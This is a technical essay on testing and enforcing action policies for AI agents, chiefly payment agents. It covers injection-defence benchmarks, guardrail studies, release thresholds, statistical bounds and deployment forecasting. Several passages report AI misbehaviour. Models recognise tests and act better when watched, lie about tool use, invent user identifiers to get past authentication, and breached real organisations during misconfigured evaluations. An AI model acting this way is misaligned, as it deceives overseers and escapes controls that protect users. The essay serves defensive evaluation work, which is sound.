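A test can also leave the model out of the attack. *Bounded Agents* (2026) directly submits the tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal, as if the attacker fully controlled the agent. The defence let no data out in these tests. Submitting the calls directly tests the rules better because the result doesn't depend on whether the attack works on the model, but it can't show how a live agent would react to the denials.

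The same benchmark can show how much a defence reduces the completion of ordinary tasks. In *CT0*, agents without a guard completed 23 of 32 ordinary tasks, and 16 of 64 attacks succeeded. One guard cut successful attacks to 4 but also cut completed tasks to 13. With another, 2 attacks succeeded and agents completed 22 tasks. PIGuard reduced DeepSeek-v4-Pro's completion of ordinary tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%.

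In *aiAuthZ*, a strict list of approved payees lowered completion of ordinary tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. Whether that was a false block depends on the intended policy, as with the unpaid bill in Yu and colleagues' banking tests, but AgentDojo counts the task as failed either way. AgentDyn makes such failures easier to see because it includes helpful instructions from third parties (*StepGuard*, 2026), so a defence that ignores everything outsiders write will fail some ordinary tasks.

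### A zero that covers 23 rules

Hong and colleagues tested their medical policy with GPT-5 as the agent. They set aside 31 of the policy's 88 rules, mainly because these weren't requirements that the agent could fulfil through its behaviour. They judged that code could enforce 34 of the other 57. The benchmark already enforced one of the 34, and ten needed medical knowledge that the researchers lacked, such as which dosage units are suitable. The remaining 23 have hand-coded checks, which the researchers call guardrails.

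| Tasks | Agent's tools | Unsafe runs | Unknown | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Raw web requests | 39.0% | 9.7% | 64% |
| Ordinary | Typed tools | 23.0% | 0.3% | 59% |
| Ordinary | Typed tools with guardrails | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| Adversarial | Raw web requests | 78.0% | 4.0% | Not measured |
| Adversarial | Typed tools | 62.0% | 4.0% | Not measured |
| Adversarial | Typed tools with guardrails | 0% | 0% | Not measured |

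The zero violation counts in the guarded runs follow from the study's design rather than from measurement. Hong and colleagues used the guardrails themselves to detect violations. In the runs without guardrails, the same code recorded each forbidden call and let it through. In the guarded runs, it rejected those calls, so no violation could occur by the code's own standard, and the researchers didn't look for any. A mistake in one of the 23 checks would go undetected in both kinds of run.

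The zero result in the adversarial test has the same limit. A language model wrote 391 attacks by combining 17 scenarios with the 23 enforced rules, and the researchers ran 50 of them. Every attack therefore targeted a rule that the guardrails covered, so the test did not cover the rest of the policy.

The 39.0% of unguarded runs counted as unsafe may include some in which the agent lacked information but did no harm. Six of the eight typed tools needed extra arguments before the guardrails could check them. To get these without changing the agent's behaviour, the researchers paused the run, went back to the moment before the call, and asked the model to make it again with the extra arguments. They then resumed the run with the original call. If the agent couldn't supply an argument, they counted the run as unsafe. If they couldn't reproduce the call after several attempts, they counted the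 run as unknown.

Hong and colleagues also tested their guardrails on CAR-bench, a benchmark for in-car assistants that has its own measure of compliance. By their count, 100% of runs were safe with the guardrails. The benchmark's compliance score, which relies partly on a language model judge, rose from 0.83 to 0.97. The remaining 0.03 could be violations that the guardrails don't cover or mistakes by the judge, but engineers can investigate the specific runs involved.

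The effect on task success is more informative, because the researchers measured it with each benchmark's original scoring. On the medical tasks, success was 67%, compared with 59% for typed tools and 64% for raw requests. The gain over typed tools is unlikely to be chance, but the gain over raw requests could be. Success on CAR-bench clearly rose, from 59% to 72%. On the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, it went from 68% to 70%, a difference that isn't evidence of a change. Hong and colleagues suggest that a denial with an explanation gives the agent a chance to correct itself before it finishes with the wrong result. These results are good evidence that simple checks needn't make agents less useful, at least for the rules the researchers chose to enforce.

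### What a release decision needs

For each action that an agent attempts, the checker records what the intended policy requires and what the engine decided. The counts for 1,000 attempted payments might look like this:

| Intended policy | Attempts | Allowed | Escalated | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits the payment | 860 | 835 | 5 | 20 |
| Requires approval | 40 | 1 | 39 | 0 |
| Forbids the payment | 100 | 2 | 3 | 95 |

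Suppose the simulated supervisor approves 41 of the 47 escalated payments, including one that the policy forbids. The agents then execute 879 payments, the 838 that the engine allowed and the 41 that the supervisor approved. Four of these are violations: three that the engine wrongly allowed and one that the supervisor wrongly approved. The team can calculate:

- *Violations per attempted action:* agents attempted 100 forbidden payments out of 1,000, or 10%.
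- *Violations per executed action:* 4 of 879, or 0.46%.
- *False blocks:* the engine denied 20 of the 860 permitted payments, or 2.3%.
- *Escalations:* 47 of 1,000, or 4.7%.
- *Task success:* the share of complete tasks that end in the right state, both in single runs and as pass^4.

The share of attempted actions that the policy forbids shows how much the agents depend on the engine to stop them. If it jumps from 10% to 30% after a model update, the agents depend more on the rules, even if the engine stops every forbidden action. If it drops to zero, the test no longer exercises the rules. One agent that repeats the same refused payment 50 times can inflate this rate, so the team should also count the runs that contain at least one forbidden attempt.

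Test results for escalated actions depend on how the simulated supervisor responds. In *Bounded Agents*, the defence reduced task success on AgentDojo by 13.9 percentage points when every action that needed approval was refused, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. A real supervisor might not respond until the next morning, or might approve a harmful action. The team should also test both of these cases, and compare the number of escalations with the number its staff can review properly.

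A release condition states the limits before anyone sees the results. This one has illustrative values:

```yaml
release: payments-41
valid_test:
  hashes_match_manifest: true
  runs_per_task: 4
  forbidden_attempts: at least 100
  runs_spoiled_by_simulator: at most 5%
release_only_if:
  money_reaches_known_fraudster: 0 runs
  group_limit_exceeded: 0 runs
  other_violations: at most 0.5% of executed actions
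  false_blocks: at most 2% of permitted attempts
  escalations: at most 5% of attempts
  task_success_pass_1: at most 2 points below current release
  task_success_pass_4: at most 2 points below current release
```

With the counts above, the policy fails because it wrongly blocked 2.3% of permitted payments. It would also fail if any of the four violations sent money to a fraudster. The most serious violations have their own limits, so good results elsewhere can't offset them. However, finding no such violations in a few hundred runs doesn't prove that their true rate is zero.

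The test requires at least 100 attempts at forbidden actions so that a release can't pass simply because nobody tested the rules. It also limits the number of runs spoiled by the simulated user's errors. The team may exclude and repeat those runs, but it should keep any violations in the results, since the agent's payment was forbidden regardless of the simulated user's mistake.

### Testing a group of agents

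A test of several agents should also vary the conditions under which they work together:

| What varies | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Message order | Paris and Rome both read the shared counter before either updates it | Payments that together exceed the limit |
| Delay | The bank's reply arrives after the agent has given up and tried again | Two payments for one invoice |
| Partner model | The reviewing agent runs on a different model | An approval message that the payments agent misreads |
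| Faulty member | The invoice reader passes on a fraudster's account number as if the user had supplied it | A rule that trusts another agent's account of where data came from |

A simulation that runs the agents one after another never triggers the race condition in a shared counter. If each payment reads the counter and later writes to it, the steps of two payments can occur in six different orders, and in four of them the counter misses a payment. For three offices that each make three payments in sequence, there are about 17 million orders, so engineers can't try them all, but they can force the risky overlaps and sample the rest. They can test the counter with scripted payments and need live agents only to see what the agents do when a reservation fails.

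Neither benchmark can produce this fault, because τ²-bench allows only one participant to act per turn and AgentDojo gives the tools to one agent. *Bounded Agents* studies delegation between agents but measured task success on AgentDojo, and in POLIS only the planner was a working model. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* goes further than most by scoring consistency and robustness to faults separately from accuracy, but it evaluates a single agent. A company that runs a group of agents will therefore have to control message order and delays in its own simulator.

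Some evidence suggests that agents do worse when they have to work with a partner. Barres and colleagues compared telecom agents that controlled every tool with agents that had to guide a customer who controlled some of the tools. When the customer took part, the success rate fell by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini. The drop may be smaller for current models, but the experiment shows that a model's results when it works alone don't carry over to shared work.

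Engineers should change one agent's model at a time so they can find the cause of any difference in behavior, and then test the exact combination they plan to release. Toloka, a data vendor that has studied model upgrades, advises companies to run the same workflows on the old and new versions. It found that GPT-5.6 typically did the difficult part of a task correctly and then kept acting. Those extra actions could affect every agent that received the results.

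A scripted program can play the faulty agent in a group. It might stop replying, send every message twice, present an old approval as new, or submit an attacker's calls, as in *Bounded Agents*. The group must avoid forbidden payments in such a run, even if it doesn't complete its task. The remaining agents should report the problem instead of waiting forever or approving each other's work.

### Keeping the test away from real systems

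Tests like these encourage agents to attempt forbidden actions, so a mistake in the test environment can cause real harm. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). A payments simulation is less dangerous than a hacking exercise, but agents could make real payments if it contained even one live bank credential.

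The policy under test can't provide the isolation, because the purpose of the test is to find out where that policy fails. The environment needs its own barriers, which should hold even if the engine permits everything:

- The network blocks all outside connections except the one to the model.
- The environment contains no production passwords or keys, and the mock bank accepts only credentials that no real bank would.
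- Customers, accounts and email addresses are invented, and a mock mail server keeps every message.
- Agents can't read or change the checker, its expected results or the controls on the network.

The team has to check the connection to the model separately, because some providers run web searches or code on their own servers, and that traffic never crosses the company's network barrier. The team has to switch those features off or replace them with simulated versions.

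Before each series of runs, a script inside the environment should try to reach an outside address and a production system, and the runs should start only if both attempts fail. During the runs, a monitor outside the environment should stop everything if it detects an unapproved outside connection. Staff should then treat the connection as a possible security incident and find out what the agents reached before restarting the test.

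## What simulated results predict about deployment

Suppose the payments policy goes through 300 simulated runs and no money reaches the fraudster. If each run independently has a probability p of such a payment, the chance that all n runs are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system never pays the fraudster in n simulated runs, the team can claim with 95% confidence that its payment rate is below about 3/n. This approximation comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the payment rate p, using the fact that the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. For 300 runs, the limit is about 1%, because a system that paid the fraudster in 1% of runs would complete all 300 without a payment only about one time in 20.

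That may still be far too high. If the company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day, a rate of 1% means 1,000 payments to fraudsters daily, and the agents get through their first 300 tasks in under five minutes. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many clean runs it takes to rule out lower rates:

| Rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Violations a day at that rate |
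|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 10 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 1 |

A small test with no failures can't rule out a high failure rate. *Physical AI* (2026) puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure. The same bound applies to the 20 banking cases in which no attack succeeded against Fable 5. For five runs without a failure, as in FORGE's planted-instruction test, the bound is 45%.

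A single violation in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the violation rate from 1% to about 1.6%. If the team then repairs the policy, it needs 300 new runs, because the earlier ones tested a different policy. It also can't keep repeating the test until the policy passes, because a policy with a 1% violation rate has about a 14% chance of completing at least one set of 300 runs without a violation in three attempts.

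Comparing two versions takes more runs than putting a bound on one. Kaur calculates that a team needs about 3,700 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. Giving both versions the same scenarios and simulated faults can reduce that number. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of interfaces between agents and networks, describes a plan to do this and to analyse the cases where only one setup caused damage.

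Thirty thousand live runs may cost too much, but a policy team can estimate two rates separately: how often agents attempt a forbidden payment, and how often the engine lets such an attempt through. If agents make at most one forbidden attempt per ten tasks, and the engine lets through at most one attempt in 1,000, there will be at most one violation per 10,000 tasks. A few hundred live runs can support the limit on attempts. The limit on the engine's errors needs about 3,000 varied forbidden calls, which a script can submit without running an agent. Each limit has its own 5% chance of being wrong, and the one for the engine is useful only if the script's calls resemble those that agents would make.

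Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same test on a system with a known fault to confirm that the test can detect a bad policy. Here the team could delete the payee rule and count how often the test detects that it is missing.

### Repeated runs count for less

The formula assumes independent runs, but runs in agent tests often aren't independent. When an agent makes 40 tool calls in one conversation, the later calls depend on the earlier ones, so the conversation is closer to one trial than to 40. Thirty runs of one scenario have a similar problem because they share the same invoice, customer and fraudster.

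Statisticians measure this overlap with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two runs of one scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if they always end the same way. With m runs per scenario, n runs are worth roughly this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the 300 runs came from ten scenarios and ρ were 0.5, they would be equivalent to about 19 independent runs, and the bound would rise from 1% to about 15%. Kaur cautions that using 19 in the formula for clean runs is only a rough approximation, but the direction of the change is right.

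Measured correlations can be higher than 0.5. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generated about 45 questions from each of its rules. The correlation between questions from the same rule was about 0.9, so the benchmark provides about as much information as 130 independent questions. More repetition doesn't help much, since the runs of one scenario can never be equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent runs, where ρ is the correlation between them. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten repeated ratings of an item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. Neither study tested agents, whose behaviour may vary more from run to run. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) did test agents, and it had to adjust its error margins because its 600 requests came from 60 originals.

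The same caution applies to Yu and colleagues' banking result. No attack succeeded in 288 runs. If the runs were independent, this would give an upper bound of about 1% on the attack success rate, but they reuse the same 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals from AgentDojo's bank.

If every run is clean, the team has no violations from which to estimate ρ. The safest course is then to count scenarios instead of runs. With 75 scenarios and four clean runs of each, the team can claim that fewer than 4% of scenarios like these would produce a violation in four runs. Running 300 different scenarios once each would support a stronger claim about violations, but pass^4 needs four runs of every task. A team that wants both can run a large set once and a smaller set repeatedly.

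Those scenarios also need to come from varied sources. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) finds that precision depends on how many sources the test items come from, and that the usual corrections give error margins that are too narrow when there are few sources. Three hundred scenarios that one engineer made from five templates may give an estimate little more precise than five scenarios would.

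### Forecasts from real conversations

Even 30,000 independent runs cover only the kinds of situation in the test. If the invoice reader often misreads account numbers on handwritten invoices and the test includes no such invoices, the bound on the violation rate doesn't apply to a company that receives many of them. As Kaur shows, a clean result puts no limit on the violation rate in use unless there is reason to think the test situations resemble the real ones.

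One way to get that resemblance is to start from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI uses on models it hasn't yet released:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
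3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, then have a language model grade each one for known kinds.
5. Treat the resulting rates as forecasts, and measure the same things in real traffic after the release.

They tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The table gives five of them per 100,000 responses, with the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.2:

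| Misbehaviour | Forecast | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Seeking needless confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator while claiming to search | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across its forecasts for these releases. The forecasts predicted the tripling in lies about tools, but the last forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

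OpenAI's post describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered, but that needs some qualifying. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March, before the release. They then improved the method and filed new predictions on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found and corrected two errors in the baselines.

With those corrections, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. They did better than estimates from OpenAI's set of difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories, but Williams and colleagues don't treat that result as confirmatory because they made one correction after seeing the outcomes.

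The method looks stronger in categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the no-change assumption in 8 of 11. That comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly where the change was large, and nobody knows in advance which categories those will be. The results on direction are more convincing. Across three releases, the simulation correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 large changes in disallowed content, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts.

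To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulated and real environments rather than from using older conversations. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A team with limited time should therefore probably make its mock tools behave like the real ones before worrying about how recent its sample is.

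Tool use is harder to simulate than chat because tthe results depend on files and services that keep changing. For this part of the study, Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff and had a language model simulate the tools' replies. The simulator could be given access to the original session, a copy of the code from that moment, a database of past tool replies, and read-only versions of network services. A second model, the judge, tried to pick the real session from a pair. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this extra material and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, which is about what guessing would give. The judge and the simulator both used GPT-5.4, so a different judge might have noticed differences that this one missed.

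OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. The method also covers only a single response, and its graders may miss deception that the model's written reasoning doesn't reveal. It may also fail when a new model lets people do things they couldn't do before.

### From model behaviour to policy

A payments team can borrow the general approach by starting its live agents from points in real traces. It can then publish forecasts inside the company, such as 100 forbidden attempts, 20 false blocks and 47 escalations per 1,000 payments, and compare them with the first weeks of real use. If the real figures are very different, the simulation was a poor guide to real use, and the team should trust the simulation's other results less.

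Accurate forecasts don't show that the rules are correct. If the limit on payments to one payee ignores Swiss francs, the team might predict the number of denials exactly while payments in francs to the fraudster go through without a limit. OpenAI's method predicts what a model will do, using its graders' definition of misbehaviour, so a policy team still needs its separate checker.

A single response is also too little for testing a policy, because much of the risk comes after a denial. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, measured how far old logs can predict the effect of a rule that refuses risky commands and lets the agent try again. They recorded 7,200 runs of a coding agent with no refusals, then evaluated two such rules. The table shows the share of runs with harm, meaning that the agent broke the sandbox's policy:

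| | From the log alone | With targeted reruns | In live runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 24.4% to 34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% |
| Rule 2 | 10.0% to 45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

A rule was to be approved only if harm was at most 25%, and the log could not show whether either rule met that limit. Treating each refusal as the end of the run gave an estimate of 24.45% for rule 1, which would have led to its approval by mistake. The targeted reruns restored the sandbox to the moment of each refusal and let the agent continue. They led to the same decisions as the live runs and used about 15% of the agent calls needed to test both rules live.

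These results are good evidence for restarting agents from saved states instead of replaying complete logs. They are weaker evidence about deployment, since the "live" runs used the same sandbox and one family of models.

### When the model recognises the test

A simulated bank may not look much like a real one to the agent. Its customers might have tidy names, and its inbox might hold only six emails, one of them suspicious. If the agent recognises the test and behaves better as a result, the measured violation rate will be lower than the rate in deployment.

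Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as real use or a test. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real conversations. OpenAI reports a rate of 5.1% for replayed conversations. The model mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`.

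A model may be able to spot a test when asked but not think about being tested while it works, so *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures the two separately. In OpenAI's tests for misaligned behaviour, the model's reasoning mentioned that it was being tested for alignment in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in real conversations.

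*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) summarises two 2025 studies in which researchers suppressed a model's awareness of the test, and its misbehaviour increased. To see how large the bias could be, let a be the share of runs that the agent recognises as tests, r its rate of forbidden attempts in those runs, and u its rate in the others:

measured rate = a·r + (1 − a)·u

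Suppose the agent recognises 80% of the simulated runs as tests, and attempts a forbidden payment in 1% of those and 10% of the rest. The team measures a rate of 2.8%. In real use, where the agent suspects a test only 5% of the time, the rate is about 9.6%. Running the simulation 30,000 times would only make the 2.8% estimate more precise. The simulation could also overstate the rate, if an agent that believes the money is imaginary takes less care with it.

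Recognizing a test affects what the agent attempts, but the engine makes the same decision on the same request in a test and in deployment. The results from the 3,000 scripted calls are therefore free of this bias. The bias matters most for violations the engine can't detect, because only the agent's own restraint can prevent them.

Replaying real traffic makes a simulation harder to recognize, though it fits poorly with the rule that a test environment should contain only invented customers. The team can replace the names and account numbers but keep the structure of real work, including its typing errors and irrelevant emails. It can then use a separate model to tell simulated traces from real ones, and remove the clues that model finds. Some clues may be impossible to remove. The AI Security Institute's case study notes that certain high-stakes tasks are themselves a clue, because models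 rarely get them in ordinary use.

Another check is to compare the simulation with log-only mode. If agents attempt forbidden payments in 3% of simulated tasks but 10% of similar real ones, the agents may have recognized the simulation, or its tools may have been unrealistic or its tasks unrepresentative.

### Tests by outsiders

An outside auditor usually can't see a company's private traffic. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether public conversations could take its place in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to ChatGPT. They then had five newer OpenAI models write new final responses for these conversations.

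The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. On the three releases that Williams and colleagues tested, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat also identified the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

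Auditors also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Leaving that reasoning out raised the average error in forecasts of misaligned behaviour only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it made forecasts of concealed uncertainty about three times worse.

Predictions based on WildChat had errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools, than in the others. WildChat contains mostly short chats and almost no long tasks with tools. An auditor of a payments agent would do better to ask the company for traces with the names removed, or to send it scenarios it hasn't seen and watch it run them. All the evidence for WildChat comes from OpenAI's comparisons with its own private data, which outsiders can't repeat.

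### When a result expires

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives statistical bounds for agents that work in several steps, and warns that such bounds hold only under assumptions that audits don't test. One is that the deployed system still matches the tested one. The release manifest can detect changes to the company's own files, but not changes in the system's surroundings.

Switching to a new model invalidates more simulated results than any other change. When Zhao and colleagues gave the old model the recorded inputs from 99 runs, it reproduced every run, but a new model given the same inputs didn't reproduce any of them exactly. Old traces can still supply realistic starting points, but a team can't assume that the new agent would have taken the same steps.

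Changing an agent's partner can have a large effect even if the agent itself stays the same. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues had one agent continue work that another had begun. The second agent caused harm in 17.8% of runs when tested from a clean start, but in 11.5% of runs in the relay. Starting it from the files the first agent had left gave a rate of 11.8% to 11.9%. The clean-start test overestimated harm here, but it could underestimate harm with other partners. Both agents broke the policy in the same relay four times as often as they would have if their violations were independent, so multiplying their separate rates would badly underestimate the risk of a double failure.

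The users can change without a new release. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more during one model's time in service than they changed from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of that variation, but a payments company should expect similar variation when it takes on customers in a new country or reaches the end of the tax year.

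Attackers change their behavior on purpose. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no finite test can rule out an attacker who does nothing until the system has passed. An attacker who knows the rules can also plan around them. Once the fraudster learns that the company stops payments above 6,000 per payee per hour, he can try to get four accounts verified under different names. He may not need a published policy to learn the limit, because the agent's reply to him can include a denial message that explains the rule.

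Telling the agent about the rules can also change the result. When Zhao and colleagues announced their safety check in the agent's prompt, the agent gave up in 181 of 400 runs, more often than predicted from logs of runs without the announcement.

| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| New model version | The whole simulation, from the start of each task |
| New or altered tool | Static checks, then every scenario in which an agent could use the tool, including after a denial |
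| New partner agent, or a new model for an existing one | The group scenarios, starting from work that the partner has really produced |
| New prompt, or new wording in denial messages | Live runs that include denials |
| A rule that only narrows permissions | A replay to find the affected tasks, then live runs from each new denial |
| A rule that widens permissions | The affected tasks and all the attack scenarios |
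| New kinds of customer or payment | A fresh sample of scenarios from recent traffic |
| Publication of the rules, or a successful attack elsewhere | New attacks, by testers who have read the policy |

Some changes come without notice, such as a provider's update to a hosted model. The team can run a small fixed set of tasks every day and investigate if the results shift. It should also track the rate of forbidden attempts in real use. With 100,000 tasks a day, even a rise from 10% to 10.5% would be statistically significant, so significance is a poor trigger. OpenAI's forecasts had a median error of 1.5 times, so a trigger set at that level might go off in half of all comparisons even if nothing had changed. A doubling or halving of the forecast rate would be a more sensible threshold. A fixed expiry date, perhaps three months after the test, would cover changes that no measurement picks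 up.

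## What enforcement at the point of action cannot reach

Even if the payments policy states exactly what the company means, the engine evaluates it without error, and every server has loaded the right bundle, the company can still lose money or leak a secret. The engine evaluates only the actions that reach it, relies on other software for its facts, and can refuse an action but can't perform one.

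### Actions that never reach the engine

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of *complete mediation*, which requires a system to check every access to every protected object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance, when the usual checks may not be running. They were also wary of systems that save time by remembering an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. An engine that works from an outdated list of payees has this problem.

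Checks on tool calls alone miss what a program does after the agent has started it. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives a similar warning about a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The rule works only if its definition of "send" covers every way the system can send a message.

Engineers find it hard to show that they have covered every route. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), which describes a gate for agent frameworks, acknowledges that its guarantee holds only if every effect goes through that gate, and that engineers have to arrange this because the paper doesn't prove it. *Governed MCP* (2026) withdrew an earlier claim of complete mediation over 123 paths and disclosed six paths with no check.

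Making the other routes useless is safer. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a design in which the systems that agents act on reject all credentials except the broker's. A bank could likewise accept payment requests only from the company's gateway, whose credentials the agent never holds. A program that the agent started then couldn't pay anyone, even if no engineer had foreseen it. The company would need a similar barrier for email, files and anything else the policy protects.

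### Checks in the operating system

*ActPlane* puts its checks in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs must go through to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. The checks therefore apply to both the agent and any programs it starts.

One experiment used 38 rules from real software projects and 190 traces of coding work, 114 of which contained a violation. In some of these, the agent broke the rule directly through a tool call, and in others, a program it had started broke the rule. The kernel checks detected 77.2% of the violations, compared with 34% to 40% for three kinds of check on tool calls. Nearly all the difference came from the indirect violations. After a language model revised the rules once in response to the misses, detection rose to 94.7%. The experiment tested the revised rules on the same traces, so the rate on new violations could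 be lower.

The other main test used 361 workplace tasks that lead an agent towards an unsafe effect, such as sending out credentials or altering financial records. Without enforcement, the agent caused harm in 106 of them. The kernel checks prevented 78 of these (74%). The remaining 28 were of three kinds:

- harmful messages, which leave nothing for the operating system to detect;
- harmful content in files that the agent was allowed to write;
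- changes inside a separate service, such as a database, that the kernel checks didn't cover.

In the last group the rules named the right effect, but the enforcement point was in the wrong place.

The 74% may be too high for other settings. A language model wrote the rules for each task after reading its description, and these tasks call for something unsafe by design, so the description warned the model of the risk. When a company asks an agent to pay its invoices, the request doesn't mention an instruction hidden in one of them. The rules also fired on 16% of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without them.

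Some of *ActPlane*'s rules block an operation before it happens, while others end the program just afterwards. Ending the program can stop the rest of a long series of file changes, but it can't reverse a payment.

Kernel checks cover more events but have less information about each one. The kernel can detect a connection to the bank's server but cannot directly determine which invoice the payment is for. *AgentBouncer* (2026), another system that checks requests to the kernel, applies a fixed policy to some of them and passes the rest to a language model, which judges whether each is necessary and safe for the task. This supplies the missing context, but the decision again depends on a model's judgement. A payments company would probably do best to check payees and amounts at the gateway and use kernel checks for the programs its agents run.

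### Correct decisions from false facts

Suppose someone saves a salary spreadsheet with the label "public". An agent opens it, the host records `confidential_read` as false, and the agent tries to email a summary to an outsider. The engine allows the email, as the rule requires.

A rule can guard against missing labels by treating unlabelled files as confidential, but it can't catch a wrong label this way, because a confidential spreadsheet marked "public" has the same label as a public price list. The host's snapshot in the Agent Control Specification has the same weakness, since a wrong value in it can look the same as a correct one.

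Suppose the company labels its files with a classifier that misses 5% of confidential files. If agents try to send 1,000 outside emails in a month, each after reading one confidential file, the engine will block about 950 and let about 50 through, even though it applies its rules correctly to the labels it receives.

If the classifier misses one confidential file, the engine can still block the email if the classifier catches a second one in the same session. But it might miss both for the same reason, for example if both are scanned letters.

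The company could make the classifier more cautious. Suppose this cuts misses from 5% to 1% but raises the share of ordinary files it wrongly marks as confidential from 0.5% to 2%. An agent that reads 20 ordinary files in a session would then have a 33% chance of wrongly losing access to outside email, up from about 10%.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, shows that for any given rate of misses there is a minimum rate of false blocks, which no rule or combination of classifiers can beat with the same information. More information, such as which department owns the file, can lower that minimum. The company can also calibrate the classifier on past files to limit its misses, but that limit may not hold against someone who disguises a file to get it past the classifier.

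Ray contrasts a rule about personal data in emails with a daily cap on transfers to one recipient. Software can check the cap exactly because it needs only the recipients, the amounts and a trusted clock. Applying the email rule requires judging what the text contains, and writing the rule in a formal policy language doesn't make that judgement more reliable.

The agent can also supply a false fact. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes models that got past authentication checks by inventing user identifiers. A policy engine can avoid this by taking the identifier from the login system.

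Deterministic rules made mistakes in an experiment in *ToolGuardian* that screened 16 tools, half of them malicious, before an agent could use any. The rules used each tool's description, its requests to the operating system and its effects in a trial run. Their best accuracy was 88%. Together with the paper's other score, this implies that they admitted two of the eight malicious tools and rejected none of the harmless ones. When the rules also used facts from the tools' source code, they exposed more dangerous behaviour but rejected more harmless tools.

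### What blocking can guarantee

Even with accurate facts, some requirements are of a kind that no monitor can enforce by blocking. Schneider studied monitors that watch a system's steps and halt it before a forbidden one. He proved that they can enforce a policy only if it meets three conditions:

1. Each run satisfies or breaks the policy regardless of what happens in other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the policy, nothing later can repair it.
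3. Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

A policy that meets all three is a *safety property*, a technical term for a requirement that some specified bad thing never happens. Ray finds the same limit for gates that refuse a tool call and let the agent carry on, as long as the gates never interfere with compliant work.

Suppose an agent pays refunds. "Never pay a refund twice" is a safety property because the violation occurs at the second payment, which a monitor can block if it has a record of the first. "Eventually notify the customer" is not a safety property because the agent might still send the notice, however long the customer has waited. A monitor therefore never reaches a point at which the rule is definitely broken, and blocking an action wouldn't send the notice anyway.

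A deadline changes this:

| Requirement | When a violation shows | What a monitor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Never pay a refund twice | At the second payment | Block it |
| Eventually notify the customer | Never | Nothing |
| Notify the customer within 24 hours | When the 24 hours have passed | Raise an alarm |
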